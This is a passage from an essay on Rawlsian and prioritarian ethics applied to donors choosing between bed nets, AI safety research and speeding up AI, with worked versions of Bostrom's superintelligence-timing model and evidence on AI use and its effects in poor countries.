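They prove that no ranking can meet both requirements if it also favours whatever is better for everyone, is never circular, and stays the same when we copy every person the same number of times. Dropping the copying condition allows a rule that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, the next 4 and so on. That rule ranks two people at 3 and 10 above two people at 5, by 16 to 15. If we copy each person once, the ranking reverses, by 75 to 66. A donor who wants to protect a child's claim against trillions of tiny gains, without ignoring trillions of large ones, has to accept some oddity of this kind.

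### The poorest generation

If the positions are generations, maximin forbids saving for richer successors. As Arrow explains, whatever the first generation saves makes it poorer and later ones richer, so the best saving rate is zero. If technology is making each generation richer anyway, the present one should run down its capital. Maximin requires saving only if the population is growing without technical progress. The required saving rate is then population growth multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly output. With population growth of 1 percent and capital worth three years' output, the rate is 3 percent of income.

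Utilitarianism has the opposite problem, since it can demand too much saving. Harsanyi notes that Ramsey's model can require a society to save well over half its income, though he thinks more realistic assumptions about what later generations would gain lower the figure.

Money spent on AI safety is a kind of saving insofar as it protects people not yet born. Maximin applied across generations therefore forbids this sacrifice by the present generation if those people will be better off than we are even after an AI catastrophe. It requires the sacrifice if the catastrophe would make one of their generations the worst off of all.

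The philosopher Jane English pointed out that generations are not uniformly rich or poor. On her view, as *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* explains, the best-off members of an earlier generation can save for the worst-off members of a later one without breaking the difference principle, but only after they have done all they can for the worst-off people of their own time. A rich donor who followed English could fund work to prevent an AI dictatorship only after doing all they could for the poor alive today.

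Rawls added a separate just savings principle. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, divides it into two stages. While a society is still building just institutions, each generation saves at a rate it can bear, so poor generations save less than rich ones. Once just institutions are firmly in place, each generation need only maintain them and their material base, and later generations have no claim to be richer than earlier ones. Picchio disagrees with Rawls here and defends a principle that requires continual growth.

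The savings principle ranks below the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity but above the difference principle. A society therefore must not raise the incomes of its poorest members if doing so means failing to preserve just institutions for later generations. Rawls was writing about capital, but an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship would destroy those institutions more thoroughly than any shortage of capital would.

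Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that no generation would want its predecessors to have left it with a high risk of catastrophe, so people behind the veil of ignorance would accept some duty to reduce such risks. This duty may not cover AI, because people behind the veil may rely only on well-established facts, and Porter and Gibbons count misaligned AI among the dangers whose status is still open to debate. They could still adopt a general duty and leave legislators to judge whether AI falls under it. The duty is also much smaller than the longtermist one, because it requires people to keep just institutions going, regardless of how many happy lives follow.

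Porter and Gibbons also rely on Rawls's requirement that citizens' basic needs be met so that they can use their rights. Rawls placed this requirement above even the basic liberties. A catastrophe could leave people unable to meet their basic needs, but people in extreme poverty already can't meet theirs. Within one society, the requirement therefore supports poverty relief at least as strongly as it supports preventing a catastrophe.

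More controversially, Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties have reason to deny that justice requires democracy, because voters know little about complex risks and elected politicians neglect distant ones. Anyone who wants to prevent an AI dictatorship for Rawls's reasons should be wary of this conclusion, since equal political liberty is part of what Rawls wanted to preserve.

### Choosing behind the veil without knowing who will exist

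Rawls rejected the idea of putting every generation behind the veil together. His parties all belong to one generation, though they don't know which. Mogensen also doubts that we can make sense of an assembly of all generations, because how much people save affects who is born, so its members would never have existed if they had chosen differently.

That leaves the parties with no obvious reason to save. Their predecessors either saved or did not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Rawls first replied that they care about their descendants. Arrow asked why Rawls allowed for family feeling but not national feeling or envy, and noted that on this basis only parents should have to save. Rawls later said, following a suggestion by Jane English, that the parties must choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

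Mogensen thinks this makes sense if the parties follow evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the option they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. Suppose each generation loses 10 units by saving and the next one gains 30. Whatever earlier people did, the parties are 10 units better off if they refuse to save. But Rawls assumes that every generation follows the same just principle, so a decision to save is evidence that the previous generation saved too. Unless the parties belong to the first generation, they lose 10 units by saving but have evidence that they received 30.

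Gustafsson raised a harder case, in which the parties can choose a principle that has the first generation consume everything and have no children. Only members of the first generation could do this, so the parties seem able to work out who they are, and self-interest then leads them to choose extinction. Mogensen replies that the inference works only if their choice causes later people to exist or not. If the choice is only evidence of how many generations there are, they can prefer to learn that there are many, most of them richer than the first, and that they may belong to one of the richer ones.

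Mogensen also observes that nothing the parties could learn would change their confidence that they exist. They would be glad to learn that earlier people prevented a lasting dictatorship, because they might otherwise be living under it, but they would learn nothing new from hearing that earlier people prevented extinction. Self-interest behind the veil therefore supports preventing extinction from AI mainly because the parties might die in it themselves.

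Porter and Gibbons answer a similar worry by saying that the duty to later generations comes from the idea of society as fair cooperation over time, not from the interests of merely possible people. That may be enough to condemn recklessness about extinction, but it gives no role to the 10¹⁴ lives on which Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate depends.

### One society or the whole world

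Rawls meant the difference principle to apply within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he rejected a global version and argued for a limited duty of assistance. Well-ordered peoples must help "burdened societies", which lack the political culture, skills or resources to sustain decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can run its own affairs, even if its people remain much poorer than others. Rawls saw this duty as parallel to just saving, because both aim at decent institutions rather than ever greater wealth.

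On this reading, a rich country that funds AI safety instead of bednets does not violate the difference principle, because the principle does not cover children in Chad. The country still owes help to burdened societies, and Rawls counted subsistence among the human rights that every society must honour. But once those duties are met, the foreign poor have no special claim to further gains, while the country's duty to preserve its own just institutions continues. This reading is therefore more favourable to AI safety.

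Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge think Rawls was wrong to limit the difference principle to a single society. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that trade and investment tie countries into a single scheme of cooperation, so the principle should apply worldwide. In *Realizing Rawls* (1989), Pogge argued for a global original position, since nationality is as much a matter of luck as class or talent. The least advantaged would then be people in extreme poverty, and governments would have to design the rules of trade, debt and patents for their benefit.

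Extending justice worldwide does not automatically put aid first, because the savings principle, if it also becomes global, still ranks above the difference principle. Protecting just institutions from an AI takeover would then come before raising the incomes of the poor. But much of the world has yet to build such institutions, and the savings principle requires less of poor generations than of rich ones. Rich countries would have to pay for most of both the protection and the building, and they could not use protecting existing institutions as an excuse for failing to help build new ones.

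Neither reading directly settles what a private donor should do with $100. Arrow points out that Rawls's principles are for choosing institutions, not for judging separate allocations of money. A donor applying them would have to ask which gift does most to create or protect just institutions. This criterion favours work on health systems, debt relief or laws against the misuse of AI, and may give less support to nets, although they save lives more reliably.

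## The argument that faster AI would help the worst-off

Besides funding poverty relief or AI safety, donors who care most about the badly off could try to speed up AI. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, people who are old, ill or poor now might lose the most from waiting for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument with a formal model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and counts only the interests of people alive now.

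### How long to wait

In the simplest version of the model, the world launches superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

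(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

A second version allows the launch to wait while safety research continues. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ today and falls at a rate r. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

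t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying that year.

The table gives the best wait when safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year (r = 0.105).

| Version of the model | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
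|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% yearly discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With the discount, and life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting strengthens the case for waiting because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting. The last row is based on the assumption that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 left than to someone with 1,390, which makes people less willing to gamble the years they already have.

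Some experts estimate a risk far above the range of 1 to 10 percent that Greaves and MacAskill report. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

Bostrom also considers a model in which safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists and researchers can test it. In this model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or become permanent. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) makes a similar argument against pausing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicting that investment would stop and be hard to restart.

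The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 means that 200 million of the 8 billion people alive die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million, since most people are unlikely to die soon. With the real rate of about 0.8 percent, the best wait in the top right cell rises from 9.4 years to about 20. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age.

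### Why priority might favour speed

Bostrom's argument about the worse off has four premises:

1. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well.
2. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.
3. An earlier launch is therefore better for these people than it is for others.
4. Their interests deserve extra weight because they are worse off.

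It follows that the best launch date is earlier than it would be if everyone's interests counted equally.

We can illustrate the first premise with the earlier assumptions that η = 1 and that life at $1 a day has zero well-being. Suppose a successful launch raises everyone to $1,000 a day. Life then becomes ten times as good for someone on $2 a day but only 1.5 times as good for someone on $100. With a 3 percent discount rate, a 50 percent risk today and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait before launch is 4.1 years for the poorer person and 8.0 years for the richer one.

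The second premise matters even more. In the version that counts only years of life, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left.

The effect of priority on the date for everyone depends on how we apply it. If a tenth of the population lives on $2 a day and the rest on $100, the best wait without priority is 7.5 years. If we multiply the poorer people's interests by 6.6, the weight from the earlier example at γ = 1, the best wait falls to 6.2 years.

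But an ex post prioritarian would apply the function g to how each life turns out, and in a catastrophe everyone dies early. Applying g this way has the same effect as the diminishing value of extra years in the table. If everyone is 30 and their past years count, even a mild γ of 0.5 lengthens the best wait from 7.5 years to about nine. Bostrom's conclusion that priority favours speed therefore holds if the extra weight goes to the interests of people who are badly off now, but it can reverse if the weight goes to lives that end badly.

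### Age and length of life

Bostrom considers the objection that poor people might have more years left than rich people, and so more reason to wait, because populations in poor countries are younger. He replies that people in the richest countries still have more years left on average than people in the poorest, though the gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

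He gives no figures for remaining years, and the claim is doubtful. If everyone in a poor country died at 60 and the average age was 20, people would have 40 years left on average. If everyone in a rich country died at 80 and the average age was 42, they would have 38. Child deaths also lower life expectancy at birth in poor countries without shortening the lives of people who have survived childhood. The second premise is much more likely to be true of the old and the sick than of the poor as a group.

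A person's age might also affect how badly off they count as being. Bostrom discusses four ways to take it into account.

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, older people on the whole | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
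| Dying before about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each at 30, and a single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far. The two have equal claims if we count total years of life.

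The third view is closest to the lifetime approach that most prioritarians take. In rich countries, Bostrom expects younger people to live longest in total because they will benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries, many babies die, so newborns have short expected lives too. He says the overall result is not obvious without a detailed analysis, so the argument is unfinished for the places where most of the worst-off people live.

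On the "full cup" view, which resembles the fair-innings view, years after about 70 add little to a person's life. Launching superintelligence early would then risk young people's normal lifespans to gain extra centuries of little value. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is a good reason to value a healthy life at 90, but someone can accept it and still think dying at five is much worse than dying at 80.

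### Whether the gains would reach the poor

The first premise assumes that poor people would share in the benefits. Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when superintelligence arrives, and that who gains from it is outside the paper's scope. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that rich people or rich countries might keep the new medicine for themselves.

The objection can reverse the first premise. The next table again shows results for the person on $2 a day, with the same discount rate, risk and safety progress. For comparison, the best wait for the person on $100 a day is 8.0 years if they are sure to benefit.

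| What a successful launch does for the poorer person | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Gives the full benefits at once | 4.1 years |
| Gives the full benefits after 20 years | 5.1 years |
| Has a 10% chance of giving the full benefits, and otherwise changes nothing | 8.0 years |
| Adds 20 years of life at $2 a day | 21 years |
| Changes nothing | Never launch |

Slow delivery makes little difference because the eventual benefits are so large. Being excluded from those benefits matters far more. If the poorer person has less than about a 10 percent chance of benefiting, they should want a later launch than the richer person does.

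Another commenter points out that superintelligence could also leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, an outcome the model omits. A poor person has less to lose than a rich one from a quick death, but just as much reason to fear centuries of misery.

Poor people can also benefit from cheaper help that does not put everyone at risk. The child least able to wait is one who would catch malaria this year, and a bed net can protect that child now. Suppose the child has a 1-in-200 chance of dying from malaria each year, and the risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth of its value with each year of delay. Launching a year earlier then removes at most half a percentage point of malaria risk and adds two points of catastrophe risk. This reply is weaker for people dying of old age or of diseases that no one can yet treat. Medical research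 could help some of them, and in the LessWrong comments Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing without superintelligence would be a reason to launch it later.

### Future people and consent

Leaving out future people greatly affects the result. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recoded the basic model to see what would happen if people now alive gave up 10 percent of their best attainable life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent risk today and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. By the formula, the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people alive now could still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

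Giving future people full weight turns the argument for speed into one for delay, unless waiting hardly lowers the risk of extinction. A year's delay results in 62 million deaths. Even if each of those people would otherwise have lived for 1,400 years, the loss is equivalent to about 1.1 billion lives of 80 years. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 90,000.

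In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing this analysis before one that includes future generations. He thinks the paper's stated limits let Bostrom disown its conclusions when challenged, while readers such as AI executives may still take them as advice. He also objects that the paper mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

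Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgical patient can refuse an operation, and if it fails nobody else dies. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, since there can be only one launch date. An early launch puts young and healthy people at risk for the sake of the old and sick, while a late one lets some of the old and sick die to protect everyone else.

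Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that we can work out how a decision would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean the paper cannot justify a launch by itself, and it explicitly does not endorse any particular policy.

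Another commenter objected to the 97 percent result. Under the simple model, the commenter noted, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrible. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that the later versions include some of what it ignores. He also said that going out and killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that egalitarians could object to the unequal outcome. The commenter's objection still applies, though less dramatically, to the version with diminishing value, in which a 50 percent initial risk still leads to a launch with a 21 percent risk of killing everyone.

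### Ranking the three options

To compare acceleration with the other two causes, suppose that a successful launch would prevent all deaths from the first day. This assumption is only slightly stronger than the one in Bostrom's model, where a successful launch immediately cuts everyone's death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year. Moving the launch forward by one day would then save about 170,000 people if doing so added no risk. On the earlier figures, $1 billion saves about 182,000 lives through nets and 80,000 through AI safety. Acceleration would match nets if the same money brought the launch forward by just over a day.

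The added risk changes this a great deal. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the result depends on the risk at launch:

- At 5 percent, launching a day earlier saves about 46,000 lives on balance, so $1 billion would have to buy four days to match nets.
- At 10 percent, it costs about 78,000 lives on balance, so acceleration does harm.

The two break even at a risk of about 7 percent. Below that level, a donor who counts only people alive now has a real argument for speeding up AI, although nobody knows how many days sooner $1 billion would bring it. Competition between companies already drives the pace of development, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could easily change it much.

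Giving extra weight to people who die young favours nets. Only about 13,400 of the people who die each day are under five, whereas nets save mostly young children. At a 5 percent risk, spending $1 billion on faster AI would have to bring the launch forward by more than seven weeks to save as many under-fives as the same money spent on nets.

Even in Bostrom's own model, AI safety research has an advantage over acceleration because it makes an earlier launch worthwhile. With an initial risk of 50 percent, if safety research removed half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, the best time to launch would be after 3.9 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 3 percent instead of 19. Anyone who wants superintelligence to arrive in time to help the old, the sick and the poor therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research. Acceleration is the better choice only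 if the risk is already low or safety research achieves very little, and even then the poor benefit only if they receive a share of the gains.

The model does not settle the choice between AI safety and poverty relief. Lives of 1,400 years would make each death in an AI catastrophe a much greater loss, but a child saved by a bed net could also live to see a successful launch. If the poor share fully in the gains, both causes become more valuable by a similar factor, and bed nets remain ahead on the baseline figures for people alive now. If only the rich gain, preventing a catastrophe protects many more years of life for the rich than for the poor, and a prioritarian would give those extra years less weight.

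## How AI's benefits and risks fall on rich and poor countries

Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early favours the poor only if they share in the gains. Present-day AI offers some evidence about who benefits and who is harmed, though far more capable systems may spread differently from chatbots.

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor either because the poor gain less or because they lose. Suppose it raises the consumption of someone on $100 a day by 10 percent and that of someone on $2 a day by 5 percent. With η = 1, the poorer person's well-being rises about half as much. At γ = 1, a prioritarian gives each unit of the poorer person's gain 6.6 times the weight, so the smaller gain matters about 3.4 times as much as the larger one. A telic egalitarian would regret the wider gap even though nobody is worse off. If AI instead cuts the poorer person's consumption by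 5 percent, a utilitarian still counts the overall change as an improvement, while the prioritarian counts it as a clear loss.

### Who uses AI

The broadest figures are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter results from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

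| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South's rate relative to the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both over the whole period.

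*The Next Great Divergence*, a summary of a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), puts nearly 70 percent of AI's 1.2 billion users in developing countries. Microsoft's usage rates seem less hopeful but imply the same share, because about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. UNDP also puts use near 5 percent in many low-income countries.

Microsoft's estimates of AI use are weakest for the poorest places. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft mainly observes Windows computers. It multiplies the share of their users who visit AI sites by an estimate of how many people have a computer, then scales the result up using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic. This extrapolation affects the estimates most where people go online mainly by phone. The formula also sets a minimum value for computer access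 to keep estimates for poor countries from falling implausibly low.

Many poor countries don't have their own figure for AI use. Ethiopia, Somalia, Uganda and five neighbours share one East African average, 7.6 percent in early 2026, and Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have the same figure, 8.7 percent. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person. This is partly because their formula for AI use includes access to computers, which rises with income.

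Data on Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, show a steeper divide. Anthropic found in September 2025 that Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected for its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Relative to working-age population, Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. In Microsoft's figures for 2025, which count users of any major AI tool, the ratio was between six and seven. The divide may be wider for Claude because people in poorer countries prefer cheaper products. Microsoft found that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese model, is two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere, The Decoder reports.

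Anthropic also found that where GDP per person is 1 percent higher, use of Claude per person is 0.7 percent higher. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalyses Anthropic's data and finds that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If so, policy, language or schooling may matter more there than economic growth.

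According to Anthropic (2026), coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than anywhere else. This suggests that many of the users there are students, who are rarely among the poorest people in a poor country. National usage rates of 5 to 10 percent are compatible with almost no use among people living on $1.95 a day.

Surveys could eventually settle this. Gallup and Microsoft have published results for 37 countries and plan to cover 140. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 81 percent of people had heard of AI tools and that 43 percent used them daily. The daily-use figure is probably a mistake, since ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026) reports that 57 percent had never used AI, which suggests that the other 43 percent had used it at least once.

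### Electricity, language and phones

Microsoft traces the gap in use to earlier gaps in what people need before they can use AI.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI use in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing AI use by internet access gives rates of roughly 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South. Lack of a connection therefore accounts for about half of the proportional gap in AI use. It is a much larger barrier in low-income countries, where only 27 percent of people have reliable internet access, according to Misra and colleagues.

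Language is another barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose languages AI models handle poorly. Using AI can also cost more in poorly supported languages, because providers commonly charge by the token, a short fragment of text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) finds that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

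Better models can narrow this gap quickly. On a standard test of general knowledge, models' accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50 percent in March 2023 to 80 percent in August 2024, while their accuracy in English rose from 70 to 89 percent. Japan's AI use then grew by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes this growth to the models' better Japanese, although new government policies took effect over the same period. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to improve their models in Japanese than in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

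AI may also be making it harder to get online. Data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips, and the market researcher IDC expects this to raise the average price of a smartphone by about 29 percent in 2026. IDC forecasts that sales of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*).

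A $150 phone already costs someone living on $1.95 a day at least 11 weeks of total consumption. The real figure is higher, because the $1.95 is adjusted for low local prices, while imported phones sell at world prices. The fall of two-thirds is a forecast, and it doesn't mean that 353 million people will go without a phone. Some of these phones will still sell for more than $200, and other buyers will keep an old phone or get a second-hand one. But anyone who does lose access to a phone loses mobile banking and contact with relatives, so AI can harm people who have never used it.

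### Trials of AI services for poor people

Some of the best evidence that AI can help people in poor countries comes from schools. In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues randomly offered Nigerian secondary-school students a six-week after-school programme of English practice with a chatbot. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 pupils in Ghana a maths tutor that works over WhatsApp on basic phones. Over eight months, those pupils improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the others.

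In both trials, the students who used AI got extra study time that the comparison group did not, so we can't tell how much of the gain they would have made with a human tutor or a textbook in the same hours. The Nigerian students also used the chatbot under a teacher's guidance, which many poor children would not have.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. It reports that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. But their patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and a donor would want to compare the assistant's effect on recovery with the effect of a bednet. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study.

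Anthropic (2026) gives examples of Claude's use in poorer countries. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses it to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team turned clinic registers into dashboards and noticed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These are a company's accounts of its own product, and they report time saved and problems found but don't measure lives saved.

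Farmers can gain from AI without owning a computer. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) gave farmers in randomly chosen Indian villages an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned it would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who learned it would come earlier spent more on inputs. The forecast did not use AI, but AI now makes such forecasts much cheaper to produce, and in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

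Prioritarians should also look at who gains within each trial. In Nigeria, students who already had better marks improved the most. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference. Owners who had been doing well earned about 15 percent more, while those who had been struggling earned about 8 percent less, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. If the two groups were equally large and started from the same income, the average would rise. A prioritarian might still object, because the losses fell on the people who were already doing worse. The trial used GPT-4, now several generations old, and a better adviser might not have harmed anyone.

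### Where the profits go

The companies that sell AI and the computers that run it are concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity in a dataset of large AI computing clusters, and China had 15 percent. In the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, reports that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, carry out 40 percent of the world's business research and development. It projects that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033.

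When a clinic in Malawi pays for an AI service, most of the money leaves the country, and the profits are taxed elsewhere. But the clinic may still get far more from the service than it pays, as it does from an imported vaccine. Free models such as DeepSeek's reduce these payments, though someone still has to pay for the computers that run them. Foreign profits limit how much poor countries gain from AI, but on their own they do not make anyone there poorer.

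### Cheap labour and projected incomes

Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) describes how AI could make poor countries worse off. Many countries have escaped poverty by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Suppose it costs $1.00 in wages to sew a garment in Bangladesh and 50 cents to ship it to Germany. A machine in Germany that sews it for $2.00 would not take the order from the Bangladeshi factory, but one that sews it for $1.20 would, unless the factory's wages fell by 30 percent.

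German shoppers and the machine's owners gain, and Bangladeshi workers lose. Total income may rise enough for the winners to compensate the losers. Within one country, a government could tax the winners and give the money to the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no government can do this across borders. Without compensation, the Bangladeshi workers would be worse off in absolute terms, which utilitarians and prioritarians both count as bad in itself.

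Most people in extreme poverty farm, mainly for themselves or for local markets, rather than work in export factories. Automation abroad would therefore do them little harm at first and might even lower the price of what they buy. The larger loss could be their children's chance to move into factory work, as hundreds of millions of people did in China, but this is still a prediction.

The IMF projects that poor countries will gain from AI, but less than rich ones. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, estimate that AI could affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. These figures include both jobs where AI replaces workers and jobs where it makes them more productive, so a lower percentage means less disruption but also less benefit. In *The Global Impact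 of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues combine similar estimates of how AI affects jobs with estimates of each country's readiness and access to technology. In their model, AI adds more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation in poor countries narrows the difference but probably doesn't close it.

In the earlier calculation using Jones's model, slower gains would reduce the extinction risk that poor people would accept. With a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, someone living on about $2.20 a day would want to run AI for 29 years if it raised their consumption by 10 percent a year, accepting a total extinction risk of 44 percent. If it raised their consumption by only 5 percent a year, they would want to stop after about eight years, accepting a total risk of 15 percent.

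UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could widen gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and governance unless governments act. It makes a historical comparison rather than a forecast, noting that in 1800 there was almost no income gap between the world's regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived much longer. The analogy shows how far a general-purpose technology can separate countries, but industrial machinery took decades to reach most of the world, while AI has reached over a billion people in three years.

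### Outsourced work and data labour

Researchers have begun to measure AI's effects on workers who already compete in a global market. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and newer and less skilled agents improved the most, the opposite of the pattern among Kenyan business owners. Higher productivity may not protect their jobs, because an employer who needs about 13 percent fewer hours to do the same work might cut staff.

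Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared writers and other exposed freelancers on a large online platform with freelancers in less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed group got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. The platform has workers in both rich and poor countries, so the result does not show whether those in poor countries lost more. The study also predates AI agents that can finish a day's work on their own.

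AI also creates jobs labelling data and filtering harmful text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (Perrigo, 2023) reports take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading descriptions of abuse and violence, which some of the workers said had traumatised them. Even the lower rate comes to more than $10 for an eight-hour day, several times the extreme poverty line. These workers' complaint is therefore mainly about exploitation, which matters more to relational egalitarians than to someone who simply gives priority to the lowest incomes.

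### Weaker defences

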